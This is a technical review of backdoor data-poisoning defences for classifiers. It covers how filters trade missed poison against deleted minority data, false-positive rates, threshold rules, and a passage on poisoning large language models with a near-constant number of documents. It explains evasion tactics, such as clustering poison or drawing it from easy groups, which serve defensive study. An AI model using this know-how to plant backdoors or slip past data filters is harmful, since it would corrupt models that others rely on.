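Nearest-neighbour filters come in two types. The first deletes isolated examples. Koh and colleagues describe one that measures the distance from each example to its fifth-nearest neighbour and discards the examples with the largest distances. Unlike a spectral score, this distance does not depend on how far an example is from the class average. Six nearly identical pictures of a rare sign would survive even if they looked nothing like the rest of the class, but the filter would discard a group of only three such pictures.

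An attacker can exploit this by placing poisoned examples close together. When Koh and colleagues did so, each poisoned example looked normal because it had others near it. They note that anomaly detectors are good at finding anomalies that arise independently, for example from natural noise. Many rare clean examples arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate the poisoned ones. Such a filter could therefore keep a careful attacker's poison and delete scattered clean data.

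The second type of filter compares labels. Yang and colleagues describe Deep k-NN, which removes examples whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours in the network's representations. It catches many labelling mistakes, and poison that still resembles its original class. In a shorter, 40-epoch version of the test, it reduced the success rate of the attack with invisible alterations only from 25% to 21%. EPIc reduced it to between 1% and 2.7% in the same version, depending on how many medoids it selected.

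Whether a label-comparing filter deletes a minority depends on what the network's representations capture. The Waterbirds dataset has about 60 landbirds on land for every waterbird on land. If the representations mostly reflect the background, nearly all the neighbours of a waterbird on land will be landbirds, and the filter will delete it. Its neighbours will be other waterbirds if the representations mostly reflect the bird. Very rare classes are at risk with any representation. If the filter checks 50 neighbours and requires most of them to share the example's label, an example from a class of 20 can never pass.

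### Searching for minorities and finding poison

Some researchers use the same signs of difficulty to choose which examples to give more weight, rather than which to remove. Just Train Twice (JTT) tries to improve accuracy on minority subgroups when nobody has recorded which examples belong to them. It trains a heavily regularised network for a limited time, treats the examples that the network misclassifies as minority examples, and repeats them 50 or 100 times in the training data for a second network. A related method, GEORGE, clusters the representations in each class and gives extra weight to small clusters.

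Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues added poison to Waterbirds and CelebA and recorded which examples these methods selected. In five combinations of method, dataset and attack, the methods selected 98.2% to 100% of the poison and 93.4% to 96.7% of the smallest group. They selected at most 12.5% of the large groups. Each figure is an average over three runs.

The next table shows what JTT selected from Waterbirds when 1% of the dataset was backdoor poison. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the number selected per 10,000 training examples.

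| | Share of dataset | Share selected | Selected per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 1.0% | 98.5% | 98 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 94.6% | 114 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 36.9% | 140 |
| The two large groups | 94.0% | 5.0% | 470 |
| Total | 100% | 8.2% | 822 |

A defender who deleted everything JTT selected would remove nearly all of the poison, but only 12% of the deleted examples would be poisoned. The deletions would also include almost every waterbird on land. More than half of the deletions would come from the two large groups, which also contain hard examples.

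These results are good evidence that poison and minority examples share a sign of difficulty, but weaker evidence that no filter could separate them. JTT only records whether its first network misclassified an example, so the poison could have had a much higher loss than the minority examples, and a stricter cutoff might have told them apart. In one of the five tests, the attacker made the poison by slightly altering pictures of waterbirds on land, so JTT unsurprisingly treated it like other pictures of waterbirds on land. The overlap is more informative in the other four tests, where the poison came from large groups.

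Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue that other measures of difficulty would give similar results, because measures such as high loss, late learning and disagreement between models tend to identify the same examples as hard.

### What the theorem on loss shows

The same paper includes what it calls an impossibility result. It might seem to prove that filters cannot spare minorities, but it does not.

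The theorem covers a problem with two labels and one two-valued attribute, such as land or water, which gives four clean groups. The attacker makes poison by taking examples from one group and flipping their labels. The important quantity is the average probability that a network gives to a group's labels. Flipping the labels turns an average of p into 1 − p, as in these invented numbers:

| Source group | Average probability with correct labels | With flipped labels |
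|---|---|---|
| A (easiest) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D (smallest) | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues assume that the easiest clean group has a higher average than any flipped group could, which is reasonable if there is little poison. Poison made from group A therefore has a lower average than every clean group, including D.

Their Theorem 4.2 extends this from averages to individual examples. Let μ_c be the average for some clean group and μ_p the average for poison made from the easiest group. Assume that the probabilities in both have the same variance σ² and that the two examples are independent draws. Then for any ε between 0 and 1, if

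σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) · (μ_c − μ_p)/2,

a random clean example has a lower loss than a random poisoned one with probability greater than 1 − ε.

The poison has an even higher loss than the minority examples. This is a problem for methods like JTT, because any loss cutoff low enough to select most of the minority will also select most of the poison. But a filter could use a cutoff between the two to delete the poison and spare the minority.

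The proof provides such a cutoff, halfway between μ_p and μ_c. For group D with ε = 0.1, it is 0.175. If the theorem's conditions hold, deleting every example below this cutoff removes at least 94.9% of the poison and at most 5.1% of group D. The defender would still have to find the cutoff without knowing which examples are poisoned.

The conditions are also hard to meet. In this example, σ would have to be below 0.03, so nearly every member of group D would need a probability close to 0.30. A real minority is more likely to include some examples that the network gets right and others that it gets badly wrong. That spread also makes the assumption of equal variances doubtful, since flipped examples from a very easy group would all have probabilities close to zero.

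The choice of group A also matters. Poison made from group C has an average of 0.40, above the 0.30 of group D, so a filter that deletes high-loss examples would delete the minority before the poison. But attackers have a reason to prefer easy groups. In backdoor tests with JTT on CelebA, the attack success rate was 97.7% when the poison came from the easiest group and 0.1% when it came from blond men. The theorem does not cover triggers, however, which let the network learn the flipped labels and so lower the poison's loss as training continues.

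The case that filters delete minorities therefore depends on experiments, such as the tests of EPIc, and not on this theorem.

### Filters that flag easy examples

Some defences assume the opposite, that poison is unusually easy to learn. A trigger looks the same in every poisoned picture and always comes with the same label, so a network can learn it faster than it learns what a bird looks like. These defences therefore treat examples with very low loss as suspicious.

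*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) presents a filter of this kind called HARVEY. It trains a network briefly on all of the data and marks the half with the lowest loss as suspects. It then trains a second network over several rounds to fit the suspects and unlearn the rest, updating the list of suspects each time. The second network becomes very good at recognising the backdoor and poor at everything else, so the examples it still fits are mostly poison.

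The clean examples at risk are now the easy ones. Zhao and Wressnegger found that after ordinary training, some clean examples had losses as low as the poison's, so a fixed cutoff could not separate them precisely. Their second network also left most clean pictures with the attacker's target label among the suspects, and HARVEY needs another split, using an earlier version of the network, to recover some of them.

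In the final results on CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network, HARVEY caught at least 98.5% of the poison in each of six attacks, but only 56–75% of the pictures it removed were poisoned. In the case where that share was lowest, it removed all 5,000 poisoned pictures and nearly 4,000 clean ones, about 9% of the clean data.

Losing easy examples probably does less harm than losing hard ones, because most easy examples have many close substitutes. It could even help a minority. If a network classifies waterbirds mainly by the water behind them, waterbirds on water will be easy to learn, and deleting some of them would make the network rely less on the water. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also expect that such filters would not harm minorities in the way that EPIc does. Neither paper tested this, however, and a small group with a very distinctive feature, such as a rare sign with a unique colour,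 might be easy to learn and therefore at risk of removal.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues object instead that a realistic attacker can add only a little poison, too little for a network to learn easily. Their JTT results support this. When poison made up 1–2% of the dataset, JTT's first network misclassified at least 98.2% of the poisoned examples. Zhao and Wressnegger mostly used 10% poison, which gives a network many more chances to learn the trigger.

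With that much poison, the low-loss assumption works better than its opposite. DBD, an earlier defence in the same comparison, treats poison like labelling mistakes and keeps the half of the data that its model fits best. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in many classes, that half contained more than 95% of the poison in each of the six attacks.

The two sets of experiments differ in how the networks are trained as well as in the amount of poison. JTT stops training its first network early and regularises it heavily, and both make any small pattern harder to learn. Longer training can change the result, and the single-pixel backdoor of Tran and colleagues worked about 90% of the time with poison at only 0.5% of the dataset. The same poison could look hard to learn early in training and easy later.

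Poison that stays hard to learn may also do little damage by itself. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues stopped JTT from repeating any of the poison in CelebA, the backdoor worked on 0.3% of test pictures, compared with 97.7% when JTT ran normally.

### Backdoors as natural features

The conflict between these assumptions illustrates Khaddaj and colleagues' point that no filter can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. Besides the hats on cats, they give examples of triggers that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and other researchers found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes networks more likely to label them "deer".

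Under this argument, a filter can still be useful, but it will fail when its assumption is false. Some defences assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape. A few assume that a model doesn't need any feature found in fewer examples than the attacker could have planted. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this last assumption unrealistic, because many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a few examples.

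Their own assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they consider a feature φ, such as "contains a red square", and let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with that feature when k other examples with the feature are in the training set. The output is a margin, meaning the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other. The strength is

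s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example with the feature helps the model on others with the same feature. For a backdoor, "correct" means the attacker's label. A successful attack has to raise g from a low value to a high one, so its strength must be large at some point along the way.

To estimate strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks in each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10, and measured how much each training example affected the networks' output on every other example. They then searched for sets of examples that strongly support one another and deleted the top-scoring 10% of the dataset, or 20% in one experiment. This reduced the attack success rate to below 4% in all eight experiments.

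This filter could also remove natural features found in only a few examples. Khaddaj and colleagues use a rare dog breed as their own example of a strong feature. Adding one picture of the breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, whereas adding another picture with sky in it changes very little.

Khaddaj and colleagues' formal assumption does not exclude this case, because it compares the backdoor only with features found in the same number of examples. If there are 750 poisoned pictures and 40 pictures of the breed, the breed can be the stronger feature without violating the assumption. This is quite plausible, since each additional example tends to help less as examples accumulate. In one experiment, poison made up 5% of the dataset, and the backdoor's strength was essentially zero in networks trained on half of the data, because they had already learned the trigger. The researchers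 had to train on only 30% of the data before the strength became large enough to detect.

If defenders knew there were 750 poisoned examples, the filter could search only for sets of that size, and a group of 40 could not fill one. But they don't know the number, so the practical version searches for sets of ten sizes, from 10 to 5,120. It scores each example by adding up its appearances in these sets, each divided by the size of the set. One appearance in a set of 10 therefore counts as much as 64 appearances in sets of 640. If the searches for smaller sets find the rare breed, its pictures could score higher than the poison.

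When poison makes up 1.5% of CIFAR-10, deleting the top 10% removes 5,000 pictures, and at least 4,250 of them must be clean. These could include many pictures with rare features. Whether they do is unknown, because the experiments used classes of equal size and measured accuracy only over all clean pictures.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature as common as the backdoor and even stronger would itself make a better trigger, so they see no reason for a defence to flag the backdoor instead. This makes sense if the only goal is to stop attackers from exploiting strong features, but much less sense for a rare dog breed. High strength there means that each picture greatly helps the model recognise other dogs of that breed, which is a good reason to keep those pictures.

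## Measured false-positive rates

The simplest way to measure how often a filter removes clean examples is to run it on data that contains no poison, where every example it flags is a false positive. Published false-positive rates on clean data range from zero to more than a third of the dataset. They depend heavily on the dataset and the threshold rule, and sometimes on the random seed used to train the network.

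### Clean datasets

In a September 2026 preprint, Tamang trained a small network five times on clean CIFAR-10 and five times on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 4,708 chest X-rays, changing only the random seed. He then ran activation clustering with the 35% size limit. It flagged nothing in any PneumoniaMNIST run. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 1,731 of the 50,000 pictures (3.46%) in one run, 1,499 (3.00%) in another, and none in the other three, for an average of 1.3%.

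Under the size limit, the filter can flag at most 1,750 of the 5,000 pictures in a CIFAR-10 class. All 1,731 flags could therefore have come from a single cluster just under the limit, which would mean that one class lost 34.6% of its pictures and the other nine lost none. Tamang does not say which classes the flagged pictures came from, so they could also have come from smaller clusters in several classes. A single cluster would explain the jump from zero to 3%, because a slightly more even split would have put the cluster over the limit, and the filter would have kept all of it.

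Tamang does not know why two runs differed from the other three. He conjectures that some networks group activations in ways unrelated to poison, such as by near-duplicate pictures or visual subtypes within a broad label, and that k-means sometimes splits a class into these groups. This would be the failure on clean subgroups described earlier, but he does not report what the flagged pictures showed.

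*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 models trained on clean data. These are fixed changes to an input that reliably make a model give a particular wrong answer. Activation clustering could not detect pictures with these changes, so a clean feature that works like a backdoor does not necessarily produce a separate cluster. However, the researchers made the changes to pictures after training, so the result may not apply to natural groups in the training data.

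Tamang's networks trained for only ten epochs and reached about 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but false alarms also occurred in tests by Qi and colleagues, whose networks reached 94%. Across three runs on clean CIFAR-10, activation clustering flagged an average of 3.5% of the pictures, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. That is about 1,750 pictures per run, so on average roughly one or more classes must have lost a cluster. On GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset, it flagged 7.1%.

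Qi and colleagues ran seven other filters on the same data. The next table gives the filters' false-positive rates in percent, each averaged over three runs. The poisoned columns show the lowest and highest averages across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, in which poison made up 0.3% to 5% of the dataset.

| Filter | What it deletes | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, poisoned | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, poisoned |
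|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | Top scores, with the cutoff set for a 5% rate | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| STRIP | Top scores, with the cutoff set for a 10% rate | 10.3 | 9.5–10.6 | 11.0 | 10.1–11.6 |
| Spectral | From every class, 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples, up to half the class | 15.0 | 4.2–48.0 | 39.1 | 17.8–49.8 |
| SPECTRE | The same number, but only from the more suspicious half of the classes | 7.5 | 2.0–22.7 | 3.1 | 3.0–10.2 |
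| Activation clustering | Clusters smaller than 35% of their class | 3.5 | 2.5–5.6 | 7.1 | 3.3–9.6 |
| SCAn | Suspect examples in classes that look like a mixture of two groups | 2.4 | 0–2.0 | 2.1 | 0.2–2.6 |
| Frequency | Pictures that a pretrained classifier labels as poisoned | 0.8 | 0.7–10.8 | 34.4 | 34.1–40.7 |
| Confusion training | Pictures in suspect classes that a deliberately confused network still fits | 2.2 | 0.3–3.5 | 3.3 | 0–2.6 |

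The false-positive rates for SentiNet and STRIP are close to the values the researchers chose in advance, so they mostly confirm that the cutoffs worked as intended. SentiNet looks for small regions of a picture that dominate the network's prediction, and STRIP checks whether a prediction stays the same when it lays other pictures over the input. A false-positive rate fixed in advance does not measure how well either signal separates poison from clean data.

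A filter's false-positive rate on one dataset can be a poor guide to its rate on another. The frequency filter uses a pretrained classifier to look for traces of triggers in an image's spatial frequencies. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images but 34.4% of clean traffic-sign images, so a defender who relied on the CIFAR-10 rate would have lost about a third of the traffic-sign data.

### What sets the rate on poisoned data

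The spectral filter's false-positive rate depends mainly on how many examples the filter deletes, and very little on how well the spectral score works. At a poison share of 0.3%, CIFAR-10 contains 150 poisoned pictures. The filter deletes 225 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 2,250 in total. Even if it catches all the poison, it must delete 2,100 clean pictures, which is 4.2% of the clean pictures and matches the rate Qi and colleagues report. At a poison share of 2%, the same calculation gives about 28.6%, which also matches the published rate.

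In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) used a much smaller budget for their comparison. Their spectral filter had an average false-positive rate of 2.6% on CIFAR-10, even though poison usually made up 10% of the dataset. The published rates imply that the filter deleted about 1,424 pictures under each of four attacks, regardless of how many were poisoned. Under one of these attacks, which hides a low-frequency pattern in the picture, only about two of the deleted pictures were poisoned, yet the false-positive rate was still only 3.2%.

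Filters that first decide which classes contain poison can have much lower false-positive rates, because they leave the other classes alone. Yuan and colleagues' own method, AGPD, first computes a gradient for each training picture, which describes how the score for the picture's label would change if the activations in a given layer changed. It then measures the angle between that gradient and the gradient of a trusted clean picture with the same label. These angles are much more spread out in an attacked class than in a clean one. AGPD treats a class as attacked if its spread is an extreme outlier among the classes, then repeatedly deletes the pictures in it whose gradients point away from the trusted picture's gradient.

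With ten trusted pictures per class, AGPD caught an average of 96.7% of the poison in twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it caught 99.9% in eight attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.14%. Most of the attacks used 10% poison, which makes the poison easier to find than in the tests by Qi and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues give only one rate per attack, so their comparison does not show how much results vary between training runs.

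A filter's results can vary widely between runs. When Qi and colleagues tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10 against the Trojan attack, with 0.3% poison, the false-positive rate averaged 3.5% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Against another attack, which blends a faint image into each poisoned picture, the filter caught an average of 65.6% of the poison, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points, so a single run could have made it look excellent or useless.

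A filter can also have a false-positive rate of zero because it flagged nothing. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, activation clustering had a rate of 0.00% in seven of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and it caught none of the poison in those seven. In six of them, poison made up about half of the attacked class, the same share at which the filter flagged nothing in Tamang's tests.

### Methods that need trusted data

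Confusion training, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, has one of the lowest false-positive rates in their table. It needs a small set of trusted clean pictures, and works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the usual way.
2. Continue training on batches from that dataset, mixed with trusted pictures that have random wrong labels. Choose new wrong labels at every step, and give the trusted pictures 19 times as much weight.
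3. Keep the pictures with the lowest loss and repeat the process on them, so that the poison becomes a larger share of the data each time.
4. In the classes that look poisoned, delete every picture whose label the final network still predicts.

The wrong labels stop the network from learning what ordinary birds or cars look like, but it can still fit the poison because the trigger appears in none of the trusted pictures.

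The false-positive rate depends on how well the trusted pictures represent the clean data. When Qi and colleagues used 250 trusted pictures instead of their usual 2,000, the rate on clean CIFAR-10 rose from 2.2% to 12.5%, and it reached 21.4% under one attack. They explain that a smaller set represents the clean data less well, so the network continues to fit many clean pictures.

This explanation suggests a particular risk for rare groups, though Qi and colleagues did not test it. A group that makes up 0.5% of the data would contribute about ten pictures to a random trusted set of 2,000, but only one or two to a set of 250. If the trusted set contains none of the group's distinctive features, the network may be able to keep fitting the group's pictures as it does the poison.

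Another method, ASSET, trains a network to have low loss on trusted data and then high loss on the whole dataset. The two effects should roughly cancel for clean examples, leaving the poison with a high loss. ASSET does badly when there is no poison. Gao, Peng and colleagues, who present a competing filter in their 2025 paper *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, found that it flagged 37.0% of clean CIFAR-10. Yuan and colleagues found an average false-positive rate of 34.6% for ASSET on poisoned CIFAR-10, though they suspect that using a different network from the original work affected its performance.

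Gao and colleagues also tested confusion training on clean CIFAR-10 and measured a false-positive rate of 6.6%, three times the 2.2% that its inventors reported. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than competing methods, so one group's measured rate is a weak guide to another's.

### Telltale

Gao and colleagues' filter, Telltale, needs no trusted data. It records each example's loss after every epoch and discards the values from before the network converged. It then compresses the rest and applies a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the loss fluctuates at different frequencies. Finally, the clustering method DBSCAN groups examples that lie close together and marks isolated ones as outliers. Unlike k-means, DBSCAN can return a single cluster when the data contains no poison.

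The false-positive rate depended heavily on the clustering method. With DBSCAN, the filter flagged 1.24% of clean CIFAR-10 images. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with k-means, set to two clusters, it flagged 51.0%. With hierarchical clustering, also set to two clusters, it flagged 42.8%.

The paper's abstract gives 0.61% as the highest false-positive rate in all its evaluations, but its results include 1.24% on clean CIFAR-10 and 0.75% on ImageNet with 1% poison. The 0.61% comes from CIFAR-10 with 0.05% poison and an attack that leaves the labels correct. With 1% poison and a simple patch as the trigger, the rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.17%. The highest of these rates, 1.24%, is for a dataset with no poison, which Gao and colleagues consider the usual case in practice.

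Telltale is also one of the few filters here with results for data other than images. On IMDB film reviews with 3% poison, the false-positive rate was 0.17%. On TREC, a collection of 5,500 questions sorted into six types, it was 0.38% with 1% poison. On two sets of spoken words, it was 0.13% and 0.27%. As with AGPD, these rates come with no measure of variation between runs.

### What an average can hide

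Most of these rates are averages over all the clean data, and many come from CIFAR-10, where every class is the same size. The average limits how much any one group can have lost, but the limit is weak for small groups. Let f be the false-positive rate and g the group's share of the clean data. A filter that deletes a fraction f of the clean data cannot take more than that from the group, so

group removal rate ≤ f/g,

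up to a maximum of 100%. This is why a rate of 1.2% could cover the loss of all 56 waterbirds on land in the earlier example. At a tenth of that rate, the group could have lost at most about a tenth of its pictures.

The next table applies this limit to some of the published rates. Class sizes are approximate.

| Filter and dataset | False-positive rate | Class | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
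| Telltale, TREC | 0.38% | Smallest, with 86 questions | 24% |
| Telltale, GTSRB | 0.18% | Smallest, with 250 signs | 28% |
| Activation clustering, clean CIFAR-10 | 3.46% | Any class, with 5,000 pictures | 35% |
| AGPD, Tiny ImageNet, attack on one source class | 0.43% | Attacked class, with 500 clean pictures | 77% |
| Confusion training, ImageNet | 0.1% | Average class, with 1,300 pictures | About 100% |

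The two results for Telltale rule out the loss of an entire rare class, but not the loss of a smaller group within a class. On TREC, the filter wrongly deleted about 21 questions, which could include every example of some rare kind of question.

The result for AGPD is more worrying than the upper limit alone would suggest, because the filter deletes pictures only from classes it identifies as attacked. If it flagged only the attacked class in this test, all of its false positives came from that class, which would have lost 77% of its clean pictures. On the same assumption, the average false-positive rate of 0.14% across all eight attacks on Tiny ImageNet corresponds to about a quarter of the attacked class. The losses would be less concentrated if AGPD had also flagged other classes by mistake.

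A filter can remove the poison without losing most of the attacked class. Against the same attack, SCAn caught all of the poison, to the precision reported, with a false-positive rate of 0.00%. Allowing for rounding, it deleted fewer than five of the 90,000 clean pictures, or less than 1% of a class.

Confusion training on ImageNet shows why a small false-positive rate on a large dataset needs careful interpretation. ImageNet has 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, so a rate of 0.1% is about as many pictures as one whole class. Overall accuracy might not reveal such a loss, because it would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points even if the retrained model misclassified every test picture in one class. The deleted pictures may well have come from many classes, but neither the false-positive rate nor the accuracy shows whether they did.

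For the spectral filter in Qi and colleagues' comparison, the loss in each class can be calculated from the threshold rule. With 1% poison, GTSRB contains about 392 poisoned signs, and the filter deletes 1.5 times that number, 588, from each class, or half the class if that is smaller. A class of 2,000 signs loses 29%, while every class with fewer than 1,176 signs loses half. The overall rate of 38.3% does not show this difference. The difference comes entirely from applying the same 588-sign limit to classes of different sizes, and it would appear even if the spectral scores were random.

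The only direct evidence of how a filter affects subgroups is a count of removals by group, such as the one Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues made for EPIc. CIFAR-10 has no subgroup labels, so false-positive rates measured on it can't show whether a filter removed, say, most of the birds photographed indoors.

Gao and colleagues examined some of the clean pictures that Telltale wrongly flagged. In two attacks on CIFAR-10, it flagged 104 and 113 clean pictures. The trained networks misclassified about 59% of these, compared with about 6% of clean test pictures. The researchers conclude that most of the flagged pictures are akin to noise. That may be true of some, but a network can also misclassify a correctly labelled picture from a small group. Telling the two apart would require checking the labels and sorting the pictures by subtype.

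## How the removal threshold trades missed poison against lost data

A filter ranks examples by score, and the defender chooses the threshold for removing them. A stricter threshold removes more poison but also more clean data. The choice of threshold can matter more than the quality of the scores.

### Ways to set the cut

The simplest rule is a removal budget, which fixes how many examples the filter deletes, either as a count or as a fraction of each class. The defender knows in advance how much data the filter will remove, but it removes as much from a clean dataset as from a poisoned one.

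A score cutoff deletes every example above a chosen value, so it could in principle remove no clean data. The value is hard to choose because most outlier scores have no natural scale. Tamang notes that raw spectral scores are not comparable between classes, and replaces each score with its percentile rank within its class. But a percentile cutoff is a removal budget, since deleting everything above the 90th percentile always removes a tenth of the class.

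Activation clustering uses a limit on cluster size and deletes either a whole cluster or nothing. Filters that delete examples in rounds during training, such as EPIc, have a stopping time, and they delete more examples if they stop later.

Each rule requires the defender to guess something about the attack. To set a budget, they have to guess how much poison there is, and to set a size limit, the largest share of a class that an attacker could have filled. The right stopping time depends on how many rounds the filter needs to find most of the poison, which the defender can't observe either.

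### The 1.5ε rule

The spectral filter of Tran and colleagues takes an upper bound ε on the number of poisoned training examples. It deletes the 1.5ε highest-scoring examples in each class, because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose.

With ε = 250 on CIFAR-10, the filter deletes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. If the bound is correct, at least 3,500 of them are clean, which is 7% of the clean data. If all the poison has the same label, 3,375 of the deletions come from the nine classes that contain no poison. Without the factor of 1.5, the filter would still delete 2,500 pictures, at least 2,250 of them clean.

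The next table shows the best possible outcome for several guesses when an attacker has actually added 250 poisoned pictures to one class. It assumes that every poisoned picture in that class scores higher than every clean one.

| Assumed ε | Deleted per class | Deleted in total | Poison missed | Clean pictures lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 1,500 | 100 | 1,350 (2.7%) |
| 250 | 375 | 3,750 | 0 | 3,500 (7.0%) |
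| 500 | 750 | 7,500 | 0 | 7,250 (14.5%) |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 15,000 | 0 | 14,750 (29.5%) |

For each additional poisoned example that the defender allows for, the filter removes another 15 pictures. On a dataset with 1,000 classes, it would remove another 1,500. A defender who guesses high to be safe therefore loses a lot of data, and loses more as the number of classes grows.

Guessing somewhat too low may do less harm than the table suggests, because a few leftover poisoned pictures are not always enough to sustain a backdoor. In Tran and colleagues' worst reported result, 57 of 250 poisoned pictures survived the filter. The retrained network assigned the attacker's label to 2.0% of test pictures with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

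### Counts and fractions

The next table shows how removing a fixed number of pictures per class affects rare classes. Suppose that CIFAR-10's class sizes shrank by a constant factor from one class to the next, from 5,000 pictures to 50, and that the attacker added 250 poisoned pictures to the largest class. The table compares a budget of 375 pictures per class with a budget of 7.5% of each class, which is 1.5 times an assumed poison share of 5%. The calculations again assume that the filter ranks all the poison first, and fractional deletions are rounded down.

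| Clean pictures in the class | Clean pictures lost, count of 375 | Clean pictures lost, 7.5% of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125 (2.5%) | 143 (2.9%) |
| 2,997 | 375 (13%) | 224 (7%) |
| 1,796 | 375 (21%) | 134 (7%) |
| 1,077 | 375 (35%) | 80 (7%) |
| 645 | 375 (58%) | 48 (7%) |
| 387 | 375 (97%) | 29 (7%) |
| 232 | 232 (100%) | 17 (7%) |
| 139 | 139 (100%) | 10 (7%) |
| 83 | 83 (100%) | 6 (7%) |
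| 50 | 50 (100%) | 3 (6%) |
| Total: 12,406 | 2,504 (20%) | 694 (6%) |

Removing a fixed number of pictures from each class deletes the four smallest classes completely and leaves 12 pictures in the next smallest, so the retrained model would have no examples of four of its ten labels. A better score would not prevent this, because that number is larger than each of those four classes.

The fractional budget avoids this, and the smallest class keeps 47 of its 50 pictures. However, it fails if the attacker targets a rare class. If the 250 poisoned pictures went into the class with 232 clean ones, a 7.5% budget would delete only 36 of the class's 482 pictures, leaving at least 214 poisoned ones. Deleting 375 pictures from that class would require a fraction of 78%, which would delete 78% of the dataset if applied to every class.

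Tran and colleagues use ε for a number of examples in their pseudocode, a fraction of a class in their proof, and a percentage in their tables of results. The difference hardly matters on CIFAR-10, which is balanced, but on unbalanced data it determines whether rare classes remain in the training set.

Later work sets the budget as either a count or a fraction of each class. Qi and colleagues used a count but capped it at half of each class, which would save 25 of the 50 pictures in the smallest class above. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* deleted the top 15% of each class, and Tamang treated the top 10% as suspicious.

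One of Tamang's runs on chest X-rays shows how a removal fraction can waste deletions on classes with no poison. He poisoned 235 of 4,708 X-rays in a two-class dataset, then ranked all the X-rays by their percentile within their own class. Of the top 235, 73 (31.1%) were poisoned, which makes the spectral score look poor.

The score was close to perfect in that run, and the budget caused the misses. The attacked class held 1,449 X-rays, of which 1,214 were clean and 235 were poisoned. Ranking by percentile removes about the top 5% of each class, which is roughly 72 X-rays from the attacked class and 163 from the other. Nearly all the X-rays the filter removed from the attacked class were poisoned, but it used the rest of its budget on a class that contained no poison.

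The 10% rule involves the same tradeoff. It removes a tenth of the attacked class, or 145 X-rays, and Tamang's results imply that all 145 were poisoned. The filter missed the other 90 poisoned X-rays because it had reached its removal limit. Removing 352 X-rays from each class, 1.5 times the 235 that were poisoned, would probably have caught all of the poison here, but it would also have deleted about 470 clean X-rays.

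### When poison is a tiny share of the data

In most of the image experiments, poison makes up between 0.3% and 10% of the dataset. The share can be much smaller in the web text used to train large language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the dataset, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data.

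If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the dataset grows, precision falls. Suppose 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, and a filter has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. These rates are invented, but they are better than those of most filters in the previous section. The filter catches about 238 poisoned documents and deletes about 50,000 clean ones, so its precision is 0.47%.

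In general, if K of N documents are poisoned, and the true-positive and false-positive rates are t and f, then

precision = tK / (tK + f(N − K)).

When precision is already low, doubling the dataset without adding poison roughly halves precision. The largest dataset used by Souly and colleagues had about 43 times as many tokens as the smallest, so the same filter would delete about 43 times as many clean documents to catch the same poison. In the example above, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0024%, or one clean document in 42,000, for half of the documents it deletes to be poisoned.

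As with the image datasets, these deletions could be concentrated in one small group. 50,000 deletions are enough to remove every document in a language that has only 40,000.

The finding also affects whether a defender should remove a fixed fraction of the dataset or a fixed number of documents. A defender who allows for 0.1% poison and uses the 1.5 margin would delete 15,000 documents out of 10 million, and 150,000 out of 100 million, even though the attack needs no more documents on the larger dataset. A fixed number avoids this growth, but a small one works only if the filter ranks the poison near the very top. At the rates above, the 238 poisoned documents are mixed in with 50,000 clean ones, so removing only 375 documents might miss most of the poison.

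The finding is also encouraging for defenders in one way, because if an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, a filter only has to catch enough of them to leave fewer than that number. A filter that catches half would force the attacker to plant twice as many, and one that catches 95% would force the attacker to plant 20 times as many. A lenient threshold could therefore be enough against an attacker who can't add many more documents, as long as the extra documents don't become harder to detect.

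### Weighing a deletion against a miss

All of these rules set the cut without considering what each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the probability that an example is poisoned, given its score. Let C_clean be the cost of deleting a clean example, and C_miss the cost of keeping a poisoned one. Deleting the example has an expected cost of (1 − q)·C_clean, and keeping it has an expected cost of q·C_miss. The defender should therefore delete it when

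q / (1 − q) > C_clean / C_miss.

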